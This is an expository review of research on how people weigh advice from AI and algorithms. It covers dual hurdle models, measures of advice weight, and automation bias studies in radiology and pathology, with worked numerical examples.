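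Some people have no answer of their own before they get AI advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied such people in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in the Asterix films, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

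In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6 per cent. In a replication with stored AI answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. Participants in the next two experiments asked for the AI's advice on about five of the six questions, far more often than Shaw and Nave's participants did. The last experiment gave participants no choice and displayed one of three stored AI answers, picked at random, beside each question. Half of its 853 participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. The figures for wrong answers in this table are what remains after subtracting the other two columns.

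| AI advice | Money at stake | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | No | 34.5% | 27.1% | 38.4% |
| Shown | No | 1.2% | 7.2% | 91.6% |
| Not shown | Yes | 39.3% | 27.1% | 33.6% |
| Shown | Yes | 7.1% | 14.3% | 78.6% |

With no money at stake, showing people the advice raised the share of wrong answers by 53.2 percentage points. The share declining to answer fell by 33.3 points, and the share answering correctly fell by 19.9. More than a third of the added errors therefore replaced answers that would have been right. Nobody in this experiment chose to see the advice, so the result cannot be explained by people who know less being more likely to consult the AI.

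Marcoccia and colleagues do not report how often answers matched the suggestion on screen, and a wrong answer could be a participant's own guess. Their scoring offers an indirect clue, because two of the 18 stored suggestions could lead to answers marked correct. One said the turtle in the film *Momo* was green, which the researchers accepted as correct. The other said a football team wore white shirts with blue trim, and the researchers accepted "white" on its own. If every participant had copied the suggestions, 1 answer in 18, or 5.6 per cent, would have been correct, rising to 11.1 per cent if everyone had also shortened the second to "white". The observed share of correct answers, 7.2 per cent, falls in that range. If many participants had relied on their own memory of the films, more of them would presumably have been right.

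The same design allows a direct test. The three stored answers about the pirate ship were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. If people adopted the advice, most should answer with the animal suggested to them. People who guessed for themselves would give the same spread of answers whichever animal was suggested.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in how often people declined to answer cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants did not know that. They won 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so a person who thinks an answer has probability p of being correct expects to gain 10p − 10(1 − p) cents by giving it, which is positive whenever p is above one half. In an earlier experiment with the same payments, people who could consult the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. Given that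 confidence, they were right to answer. Their mistake was to believe the AI, and they may have had little to judge it by.

The weight on advice cannot be calculated for someone with no answer of their own, because the formula needs an initial estimate. Such a person can decline, guess or adopt the advice, but cannot adjust partway. The theory of insufficient adjustment also predicts that they will adopt it, because someone who finds almost any value plausible has no reason to move away from the advice. Adoption by people who know nothing about the question therefore does not favour replacement over adjustment. The 19.9-point fall in correct answers is stronger evidence for replacement, although some of the people who account for it may have had only a faint memory of the film. In the earlier experiment, participants who answered without AI and had no money at stake rated their confidence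 at only 29.6.

Experiments that ask for a judgment before giving advice may hide these people. A participant who would rather say "I don't know" has to give a number, perhaps 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researcher then measures movement from a figure the person never believed. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their participants with those in earlier research on advice, who typically moved only about a third of the way towards the advice. Part of the contrast may arise because the earlier research required everyone to start with an estimate.

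## The view that people first choose, then average

When people revise an estimate after seeing another person's, they sometimes report the other person's figure and sometimes report one halfway to it. Adjusting too little from an implausible figure should never produce the first answer, and adopting the figure should never produce the second. Soll and Larrick (2009) concluded that people have two basic strategies, choosing one of the two numbers or averaging them. In a third account of commission errors, which builds on this finding, people who see advice first decide whether to ignore it, take it or combine it with their own estimate, and weigh the two numbers only if they decide to combine them. The same person may do any of these on different occasions.

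Choosing puts the weight on advice at exactly 0 or 1, and averaging puts it in between, so the weights form three clusters. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) report in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* that participants in Soll and Larrick's four experiments chose in close to half of the cases and averaged in about a fifth. In the rest, more than 30 per cent, they weighted the two estimates unequally.

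Himmelstein and Budescu put the usual mean weight of advice at 0.2 to 0.3. Researchers have taken this to show that people give their own opinion more weight than the advice. But people who keep their initial estimates pull the mean down, and those who compromise may weigh the two numbers equally. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) suggests that people can average. Its participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate, but averaged when they combined other people's estimates.

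### What each strategy costs

Averaging works well because two people's errors often fall on opposite sides of the truth and partly cancel. Bednarik and Schultze calculate how much weight the advice deserves if neither person consistently errs in one direction:

best weight on advice = person's error variance / (person's error variance + adviser's error variance)

If the person's error variance is 3 and the adviser's is 1, the advice deserves a weight of 0.75. A simple average would have an error variance of (3 + 1)/4 = 1, the same as the adviser alone. Someone who can only average or choose should therefore average unless one source's error variance seems more than three times the other's, and in that case choose the better source.

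These calculations cover errors over many cases, but an adviser who is good on average can still be far off on one slide. On the invented slide, the true share is 18 per cent, the pathologist's initial estimate is 20 and the software shows 60. Declining the advice leaves an error of 2 points, reporting the midpoint of 40 gives an error of 22, and adopting the advice gives an error of 42. Choosing can therefore produce either the smallest error or the largest. Bednarik and Schultze find more generally that choosing does badly when people misjudge which estimate is better, whereas a weighted average still includes some of the better one.

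### The dual hurdle model

Himmelstein and Budescu turn this account into a hurdle model, a statistical model that separates whether something happens at all from how much of it happens. Theirs has two hurdles because people can avoid weighing their own estimate against the advice either by keeping their estimate or by adopting the advice outright.

The model starts with the choice. On each occasion, a person declines, adopts or compromises with these probabilities:

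P(decline) = e^a / (1 + e^a + e^b)

P(adopt) = e^b / (1 + e^a + e^b)

P(compromise) = 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are each the sum of the effects of the factors the researcher thinks matter, such as the distance between the initial estimate and the advice. The person is more likely to decline than to compromise when a is above 0, and more likely to adopt than to compromise when b is above 0.

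If the person compromises, the model draws a weight on advice from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The parameter μ sets the mean weight, and φ sets how tightly the weights cluster around it. Both can depend on the same influences as the choice, but with separate coefficients. Distance might therefore make people more likely to decline without changing how far compromisers move, or the reverse.

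Suppose that 100 pathologists all estimate 20 for the slide and then see the software's 60. Let a be 0 and b be −0.69, so that e^a is 1 and e^b is 0.5. The denominator is 2.5, which gives probabilities of 0.4 for declining, 0.2 for adopting and 0.4 for compromising. If μ is 0.4 and φ is 10, a typical compromiser moves 16 of the 40 points and reports 36, and about two-thirds of compromisers report something between 30 and 42. The mean weight for the whole group is:

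0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36

The table compares this group with two others whose mean weight is higher.

| Group | Decline | Adopt | Compromise | Compromisers' mean weight | Overall mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| More adoption | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Larger compromises | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The last two groups have the same mean for different reasons. In one, ten more pathologists report the software's 60. In the other, the number reporting 60 does not change, but the typical compromise rises from 36 to 46. A researcher who compares only means would conclude that the two groups respond to the software in the same way.

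### What counts as a choice

Himmelstein and Budescu describe choosing as low-effort and averaging as high-effort. But the model does not measure effort, and it infers the choice from the final answer, so it cannot distinguish a considered decision to adopt the advice from copying the figure.

Rounding can also make averaging look like choosing. A pathologist who answers in steps of ten, estimates 20 and then sees 30 has no number in between to report. The model treats their answer as declining or adopting the advice, even if they weighed the two figures and rounded the result. Answers that move away from the advice or past it cause a related problem, because a beta distribution covers only weights between 0 and 1. If researchers reset negative weights to 0, a pathologist who went from 20 down to 12 counts as declining the advice.

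Some evidence from memory suggests that people who decline advice give it no weight, rather than a weight so small that their adjustment rounds to zero. In the doctoral thesis *Information Uptake*, Schweickart (2015) had participants answer estimation questions, see numerical advice, revise their answers and then try to recall their initial estimates. People who learn new information often remember their earlier estimates as closer to it than they were, an effect called hindsight bias. Schweickart found this bias only when participants had used the advice. If people who declined had felt a slight pull, their memories might have shifted slightly too. But they had also given the same number twice, which would make it easier to remember and might explain why they showed no bias.

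### Why people move further for an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested whether people use the same advice differently when they believe it comes from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. The advice was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, but the researchers told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from participants in a past study. The mean weight on advice was 0.45 in the first group and 0.30 in the second.

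The spread of the weights suggests that the group means combined different strategies. The standard deviation was 0.37 among people who saw the algorithm label. A single-peaked distribution between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.33, so the weights must have clustered in more than one place.

Himmelstein and Budescu applied the dual hurdle model to data from Logg and colleagues. They found that people were more likely to adopt advice outright if they thought an algorithm had produced it, but those who averaged it with their own estimate did not give it more weight. Logg and colleagues had found that experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and had a weaker preference for algorithms. In the reanalysis, however, both experts and lay people were more likely to adopt advice from an algorithm.

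The man weighed 164 pounds, so the advice of 163 was almost exactly right and adopting it was the best response. Whether the label would also lead people to adopt a wrong figure depends on whether they could tell it was wrong. The researchers told the algorithm group only that an algorithm had calculated 163 from the estimates of people in a past study. Participants would have had no more reason to doubt a wrong but equally believable figure with the same description, though they might have responded differently to a figure of 300 pounds.

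Himmelstein and Budescu also reanalysed the forecasting experiments from their paper *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (2023). Their earlier analysis had missed a preference for algorithms in forecasts about the more distant future, but with the new model they found this preference in the choice stage. The distance between a person's forecast and the advice often affected the choice and the averaging differently.

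### Near and distant advice

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, examined distance more closely than earlier studies, which had reported that people give advice less weight the further it lies from their own estimate. Those studies grouped distances or weights into a few broad categories, which could have hidden a rise and fall in weight within a category.

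In their first experiment, 27 students estimated 60 airline distances between European capitals. After each estimate, they saw advice that supposedly came from a person who had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier experiment. In fact, a program calculated the advice from the student's own estimate, adding or subtracting between 5 and 75 per cent in steps of 5.

When the advice was closest to their initial estimate, students kept that estimate in about 80 per cent of cases. This share fell quickly as the distance grew and was roughly stable at distances of 20 per cent or more. The mean weight on advice therefore rose steeply with distance, then declined slowly. In a second experiment, 31 students estimated the calories in foods. The pattern was similar, although they kept their initial estimates somewhat less often.

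Schultze and colleagues suggest that people treat advice close enough to their own estimate as equivalent to it and see no reason to change. Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis supports this, because it attributes the low weight people give near advice to their decisions to decline it. They trace people's more general tendency to favour their own estimates to the averaging step. Rounding may explain part of the effect of near advice. A student who estimates 400 kilometres and sees 420 can compromise only by writing a number like 410, which is more precise than most people's guesses.

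Students hardly changed their answers after seeing advice close to their own, but they became more confident in them. The gain in confidence shrank as the advice got further from their answers and disappeared at a distance of around 35 to 40 per cent. A pathologist who wrongly estimates 30 for the invented slide and sees 32 from the software might therefore keep the wrong answer and feel surer of it. The weight on advice would be 0, even though the software had reinforced the mistake.

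Much of the advice in this experiment was worse than the students' own estimates because the program ignored the true distances. If two capitals were 1,000 kilometres apart and a student estimated 800, the program could show anything from 200 to 1,400 kilometres, but only advice between 800 and 1,200 would be closer to the truth. That range covers 9 of the 30 possible deviations. Schultze and colleagues analysed how far students moved their estimates and how confident they became, without separating helpful advice from harmful advice.

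Students changed their answers more the further away the advice was, and the increase was close to linear up to the largest distance. This does not fit well with the theory of insufficient adjustment, which predicts that people stop at the same plausible value however far beyond it the advice lies. The theory could still hold if students found almost any distance plausible, but then they should have adopted most of the advice. If people instead compromise by giving the advice a fairly constant weight, the change should grow in proportion to the distance, and larger errors by the adviser should do more harm.

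### Whether people move and how far they go

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, developed a simpler two-step model in which a person first decides whether to use the advice ("activation") and then how much to change their answer ("integration"). They tested it with more than 1,100 people recruited online.

The main experiments used four tasks, each with two possible answers. Participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. They answered on a slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, saw advice on the same scale, and answered again. The researchers labelled identical advice as coming from either an AI or people. The advice was actually based on the average answer of about 50 earlier participants.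 Half of the time, the researchers shifted this average either towards the correct answer or away from it.

Participants counted as activated if they moved the slider by at least 3.5 per cent of its length. The table shows how often they did so.

| Task | Advice accuracy | Moved, AI label | Moved, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 76.6% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Cities | 80.5% | 54.5% | 48.2% |
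| Sarcasm | 78.9% | 34.0% | 39.8% |
| Income | 73.4% | 47.5% | 41.8% |

The AI label made people more likely to move on every task except sarcasm, the only task where most participants expected people to do better than an AI. Among those who moved, the weights on advice did not differ significantly between the two labels on any task. In a regression, believing that the adviser was suited to the task made people more likely to move, with a coefficient of 0.244, but the coefficient for how far they moved was 0.001.

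By contrast, people who were sure of their initial answer moved less often, and moved less far when they did, so the two steps are not entirely separate. Participants who were already at the end of the slider could not become more certain when the advice agreed with them, and the model counts this as a decision not to use the advice.

This model has only one hurdle, so it treats compromising and adopting as the same decision. It shows that the AI label led more people to move toward the advice on three tasks, but not whether those additional people adopted the advice or moved partway. The reanalysis of Logg and colleagues would suggest that they adopted it. The regressions also don't distinguish correct advice from wrong advice, and the advice was right about three-quarters of the time.

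Vodrahalli and colleagues then tested the model with 37 dermatologists, who judged from a photograph whether to biopsy a skin lesion. The advice came from a real AI system that was right on 83.3 per cent of the images, although the researchers told some dermatologists that it came from people. Accuracy rose from about 68 to 74 per cent whichever label the dermatologists saw, and they changed their answers by more than the threshold just under 30 per cent of the time. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to change their answers, but experience had no significant effect on the size of the changes they made.

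The experienced staff in the pathology experiment relied less on the software, perhaps by ignoring it more often or by adjusting their estimates less toward its advice. The two-week delay between sessions makes it hard to tell which, because a pathologist probably does not remember the initial estimate well enough to repeat it exactly.

Separating the decision to revise from the size of the revision also helps in studies of opinions. *First Impressions* (2026) measured how AI summaries and user reviews changed people's ratings. Depending on the condition, 23 to 60 per cent of observations showed no change, most commonly for AI summaries that agreed with the reviews. The researchers had planned a single linear model, but added a hurdle model because the linear model mixed the two steps. Because these ratings are opinions, they cannot show how people respond to a factual error.

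### How common each response is

The largest body of evidence on the dual hurdle model comes from a 2026 conference abstract, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, in which Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judgment-first studies. Participants most often compromised, and they adopted the advice outright relatively rarely. Studies and participants both varied widely, and in some studies participants declined the advice more often than they compromised. Himmelstein is a co-author, so this is not an independent test of his model.

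Compromising was also the most common response in Soll and Larrick, where participants averaged the two numbers or weighted them unequally in just over half of the cases. In the remaining cases, close to half, they chose one number, either keeping their own estimate or adopting the other. Both sets of results are consistent with people often choosing one number, usually their own.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The only factor found to have a separate effect on the overall weight on advice was information about the adviser that suggested the advice was good. Because the analysis used the overall weight, it could not show whether such information led more people to adopt the advice or led the same compromisers to move further. Schweickart's first three experiments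 point to adoption. Participants estimated the populations of countries, saw figures from sources of varying credibility and estimated again. More credible sources had more influence because more people adopted their figures.

If credibility mainly affects adoption, a trusted aid that makes an occasional large error could be especially harmful, because many of its users would adopt the error in full. In their abstract, Helmer and colleagues do not give percentages or say how much of the advice came from algorithms or was wrong. Their data probably include little deliberately poor advice. Daschner and Obermaier, in *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?*, write that research on algorithmic advice in forecasting has largely ignored the risk of using it.

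The share of people who reject the advice also depends on the experiment's setup. Schweickart found that participants rejected the new figure more often when they could see their own earlier estimate while making the final one. Many judgment-first experiments ask for both answers within moments of each other, so participants can easily repeat the first one even if it is no longer on the screen. A pathologist who opens a case with the software's 60 already displayed has no earlier number to repeat, and can reject the figure only by working out another one.

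## Where wrong answers fall on a graded scale

Imagine two groups of ten pathologists judging a slide on which 40 per cent of the cells are cancerous. All would answer 40 without help, but the AI software shows them 70. In one group, everyone answers 55. In the other, five people keep their 40 and five report 70.

| | Everyone answers 55 | Five answer 40, five answer 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final answer | 55 | 55 |
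| Mean weight on advice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean error | 15 points | 15 points |
| People with a wrong answer | 10 | 5 |
| People who match the advice | 0 | 5 |
| Distance from each wrong answer to the advice | 15 points | 0 points |

The two groups have the same average, although everyone who answered 55 compromised and nobody in the split group did. The weight of 0.44 in the pathology regression is also an average, so either pattern could have produced it. Counting errors does distinguish the groups, but which one looks worse depends on the definition of an error. If every answer that differs from the truth is an error, the people who compromised made twice as many errors as the split group. If only answers that match the software are errors, the people who compromised made none and the split group made five.

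Plotting the individual answers distinguishes partial adjustment from wholesale adoption if the advice is far enough from what people would have said anyway. If the answers around 40 and around 70 each have a standard deviation of 5 points, they form two clear humps. If the software had shown 50 instead of 70, the clusters would merge into a single hump centred on 45, because two equal bell-shaped clusters have separate peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The result would look much like a group in which everyone compromised, but with a standard deviation of about 7 points instead of 5.

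Calculating each person's weight on advice doesn't solve the problem of random variation in their answers. A random 5-point shift in the final answer changes the weight by 0.17 when the advice is 30 points from the first answer, but by 0.5 when it is 10 points away. Small errors by an aid are therefore weak evidence of how people follow it. Large errors are better evidence, but people notice them more easily and may reject the advice for that reason.

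### Error proximity and its control group

A wrong answer close to the aid's output may have nothing to do with the aid, because hard cases can mislead people and software alike. If a slide is full of inflammatory cells that resemble tumour cells, the software might show 60 and an unaided pathologist might also say 60. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) make a similar point about a model that predicts apartment prices. A final estimate close to the model's prediction does not show that the person moved towards it.

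Error proximity measures how close a wrong answer lies to the aid's output, compared with how close it would lie without the aid. To estimate it, researchers need a control group that answers the same questions without advice. They then score the control group's answers against the advice the other group saw.

Suppose 100 pathologists judge the invented slide from earlier, where the true figure is 18 per cent and the software shows 60, and another 100 judge it without the software.

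| Answer | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by the 25 per cent rule | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong, more than 5 points from 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong, within 5 points of 60 | 10 | 30 |

Of the 50 wrong answers given with the software, 30 were close to its figure. But 10 people gave such answers without seeing that figure, so the software accounts for about 20 of the 30.

The comparison should include everyone, not only the people who were wrong, because the advice changes who is wrong. Suppose the 20 more distant wrong answers in the control group were all around 5 per cent. Those would be correct under the 25 per cent rule, so suppose the researcher instead requires an answer within 10 points of the truth. The software's high figure might then lead 15 of these people to raise their answers enough to be correct, while the 10 answers near 60 stay the same. The share of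 wrong answers near the software's figure would rise from 10 in 30 to 10 in 15, even though the software had drawn nobody to that figure.

### Overpriced apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments on price estimates, with 3,800 participants recruited online. The model was a formula fitted to apartment sales on the Upper West Side of New York. Its simpler version used two facts about each apartment:

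predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula worked well for ordinary apartments, but it does not account for how many bedrooms go with the bathrooms. The researchers exploited this by inventing an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000.

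In the first experiment, 252 of the 1,250 participants had no model. The others saw the model's prediction for each apartment, and some of them also saw the formula. Everyone practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. They then estimated the prices of another ten ordinary apartments, followed by two with too many bathrooms. For each of these twelve, the participants with a model guessed its prediction before seeing it.

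People priced ordinary apartments more accurately with the model than without it, and would have done even better by copying it. For unusual apartments, people with the model gave higher prices than people without it. One of these was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with the model estimated its actual price less accurately than people without it, but more accurately than the model did. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, had very similar results.

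The difference from the group without a model is good evidence that wrong advice influenced people, because the unusual apartments alone cannot explain it. Not everybody adopted the model's figure, since people with the model made smaller errors on average than the model did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect anchoring. But the tests compare averages, and a mixture of people who copied the model and people who ignored it would also produce average errors between the model's and those of the unaided group. The invented apartment never sold, so no answer to it is strictly wrong.

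When participants gave their final estimates, they also had their own guesses of the model's predictions in view. Participants who could see the two-feature formula made better guesses than the others. When the model overpriced an apartment, a good guess of its prediction would also be too high. A final estimate near the model's prediction could therefore partly reflect a guess the person made before seeing that prediction.

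The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step. Some of its 800 participants saw a message pointing out that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. On average, their estimates were further from the model's high prices than those of people who saw no message. The average does not show whether more people rejected the model's price outright or the same number moved further from it.

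A pilot for the third experiment showed that a control group must also be unfamiliar with the aid. Participants estimated an apartment's price, saw the model's prediction, revised their estimate, and went on to the next apartment. Even before seeing the prediction for an apartment, those who could see the two-feature formula gave estimates closer to it than other participants did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned what the formula added for each bathroom and square foot. In the final version, the researchers therefore collected all twelve initial estimates before mentioning the model.

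The same thing could happen in a laboratory. Pathologists who have used a program for a year may have learned to give estimates like the program's, even on slides where they have not seen its output. Using those unaided estimates as the control would hide part of the program's influence.

### Scores that lose the direction of movement

Several common variants of the weight on advice lose its direction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues calculate it from absolute distances, ignoring the sign. Other researchers clip it, resetting weights outside the range from 0 to 1. The normalised ratio from the pathology experiment ignores direction too:

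normalised ratio = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The next table applies all of these to a person who starts at 30 and sees advice of 50.

| Final answer | Weight on advice | Clipped weight | Weight without signs | Normalised ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 20 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
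| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

If the advice is 50, a person who goes from 30 down to 20 has a normalised ratio of 10/(30 + 10), or 0.25, the same as a person who goes from 30 up to 35. The ratio equals the weight on advice when the answer lies between the initial estimate and the advice. Outside that range, it approaches 0.5 as the answer gets further away.

The weight can be even more misleading when it ignores whether a person moved toward or away from the advice. The person who ends at 10 then scores 1, the same as someone who adopts the advice exactly. Clipping avoids that mistake but adds people to the clusters at 0 and 1 who do not belong there. For example, the person who ends at 60 counts as having adopted the advice.

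These errors don't cancel out in an average. If people ignore advice of 50 but reconsider their estimate of 30, and half move up to 40 and half down to 20, their mean weight on advice is correctly 0. Clipping raises the mean to 0.25, removing the signs raises it to 0.5, and the normalised ratio gives 0.38. Rosbach and colleagues warn that clipping may push the mean towards the centre of the scale and hide the true size of the effect, and in this example it creates an effect where none exists.

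A plot of the final answers themselves avoids all of these problems if the truth, the initial estimate and the advice are also marked on the scale.

### Rounding and near matches

The tolerance for counting an answer as an adoption has to match how people round. If pathologists answer in steps of ten and the software shows 64, someone who adopts its answer by writing 60 would be counted with a tolerance of 5 but missed with a tolerance of 2.

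A wider tolerance also counts some compromises as adoptions. With an initial estimate of 20 and advice of 60, a tolerance of 5 counts any answer from 55 to 65 as an adoption, including 55, which gives the advice a weight of 0.875. That does little harm when the gap is 40 points. But if the advice were 28, the same tolerance would run from 23 to 33 and include most of the possible compromises. An answer of 24 would be within 5 points of both the initial estimate and the advice. The advice therefore needs to be more than twice the tolerance away from the initial estimate. It also needs to be that far from the truth, or a correct answer could count as an adoption.

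Answers are more likely to match round advice by chance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues rounded the model's predictions to the nearest $100,000, and people guessing the price of a New York apartment naturally round that way too, so a participant could easily arrive at $1.2 million independently. An exact match to a figure such as $1,190,000 would be much stronger evidence that the participant adopted the advice, but anyone who adopted that figure and then rounded it would appear to have adjusted slightly. The control group helps here too, because its members never saw the advice and their answers show how often matches happen by chance.

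### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Categories 1 to 5 run from normal to highly suspicious, and 1 and 2 both mean no sign of cancer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

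| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced readers had read mammograms for an average of five months and the very experienced readers for almost eleven years.

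The drop from about 80 to 20 per cent is between mammograms that came with a correct suggestion and different mammograms that came with a wrong one, not between the same judgments before and after advice. In a review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) credits the experiment with strong internal validity, partly because it compares readers with themselves. But the wrong suggestions belonged to 12 particular mammograms, and nobody rated those without a suggestion. If those 12 were harder than the rest, readers would have made some of these errors anyway.

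Difficulty is unlikely to explain everything. Readers with five months of experience did almost as well as readers with eleven years when the suggestion was right, but less than half as well when it was wrong. Without the AI's influence, the less experienced readers should have done worse in both situations. Correct suggestions probably raised their accuracy, and wrong ones probably lowered it. They were also more likely than the other groups to follow a suggestion that was too high.

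The percentages do not show which wrong categories the readers chose, and those choices can distinguish partial adjustment from adoption only if a category lies between the correct one and the AI's suggestion. If the correct category is 2 and the AI suggests 3, a half-persuaded reader must answer 2 or 3, and an answer of 3 could be an adjustment, an adoption or a rounded average. If the AI suggests 4 instead, an answer of 3 is a partial adjustment and an answer of 4 is an adoption.

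Readers also often match the AI's wrong suggestion by chance on such a short scale. When the truth is 5 and the AI suggests 4, every reader who errs by one category matches the AI, because there is no category above 5. When the truth is 3, a reader who errs by one category will choose 2 or 4, and will often match a wrong suggestion by luck. An unaided group rating the same mammograms would show how often this happens.

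In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues had 92 radiologists rate both breasts in 15 mammograms, for 30 ratings each. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were deliberately wrong, four too high and four too low. Six were wrong by one category and two by two categories. A one-category error leaves no category in between, so only the two larger errors can be used to test whether radiologists moved partway toward the AI's rating. The researchers chose mostly small errors because these are more realistic and because many large ones might have made participants distrust the AI.

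Radiologists were right 78 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28 per cent when it was wrong. When the suggestion was too high, 58 per cent of ratings were also too high, and when it was too low, 73 per cent were also too low. These average 65.5 per cent. Since 72 per cent of ratings were wrong when the suggestion was wrong, about nine in ten of those errors were in the same direction as the AI's. This strongly suggests that the AI influenced the radiologists, although ratings near the ends of the scale have little room to err in the other direction.

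On average, ratings were furthest from the truth for the two suggestions that missed by two categories. This is consistent with people following the AI further when it is more wrong, but an average still can't distinguish partial adjustment from wholesale adoption. If the truth is 2, the suggestion is 4 and the mean error is one category, everyone may have answered 3, or half may have answered 4 and half 2.

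The experiment had no group without AI. Participants had to click a button to see each suggestion, and they did so for 84 per cent of the mammograms. They were right 65 per cent of the time when they looked and 61 per cent when they didn't. But the cases where they didn't look cannot serve as a control group. The correct answers in those cases were mostly on clearly normal or clearly abnormal images, so participants may have skipped the suggestion because they felt no need for it.

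Scoring rules can also hide partial adjustment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which trainee radiologists rated breast images on the same five categories. An answer counts as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. For accuracy, the scoring groups the categories into benign (1 and 2), intermediate (3) and malignant (4 and 5). If the truth is 2, the AI suggests 5 and the trainee answers 3, the answer is inaccurate but does not count as automation bias, even if the trainee would have answered 2 without the AI and so moved partway toward its suggestion.

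### Following individual ratings

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared individual ratings made with and without AI. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, and rated each section of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). Each radiologist judged every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. Each session mixed scans with and without the AI, so practice should have affected both conditions about equally.

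The researchers selected ten scans on which a working software system had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. They plotted how each reader's rating of the marked spot changed. The table shows how many of the 30 ratings in each group were 1, the correct and most confident answer.

| Readers | Rated 1 without AI | Rated 1 with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
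| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Readers reported at least some suspicion of an aneurysm in 50 of the 90 ratings made with the AI, and in 34 without it. The software had mostly marked loops and small widenings in an artery, which people can also mistake for aneurysms. Kim and colleagues' comparison suggests that the software accounts for about 16 of the 50 suspicious ratings, 12 of them from the three inexperienced readers.

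The four-point scale allows a partial response. A reader who accepts the software's mark should answer 3 or 4, while a 2 means that an aneurysm is unlikely but possible. Among the inexperienced readers, the share of marked spots rated 1 fell by 40 percentage points. Their specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared, fell by only 15 points, from 81 to 66 per cent. Since a 2 still counted as clearing the patient, many of the ratings that changed from 1 probably became 2.

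This inference is rough, because specificity depends on the whole scan, not only the marked spot, and its fall was not statistically significant. The recommendations for further tests are consistent with the inference. With the AI, inexperienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 marked spots, up from 9. They recommended the more invasive test, in which doctors inject dye into the arteries, once in each condition.

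These readers seem to have been partly persuaded by wrong advice, but the software gave them a mark, not a rating, so the distance between a rating of 2 and the advice can't be measured exactly. A reader who gave a 2 may also have become less certain without changing their verdict. The readers saw the software's marks before examining the original images, so their ratings don't show whether they started from the mark or from their own impression. Their recommendations are even harder to interpret as beliefs, because two radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up anything the AI had marked, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm.

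## What changed yes-or-no answers can show

Many decisions have only two possible answers, such as whether to test a tumour sample or send it back, and whether to order a biopsy. In judgment-first experiments, researchers can count how often people switch from their initial answer to the aid's. People can switch after a small adjustment or by adopting the advice outright.

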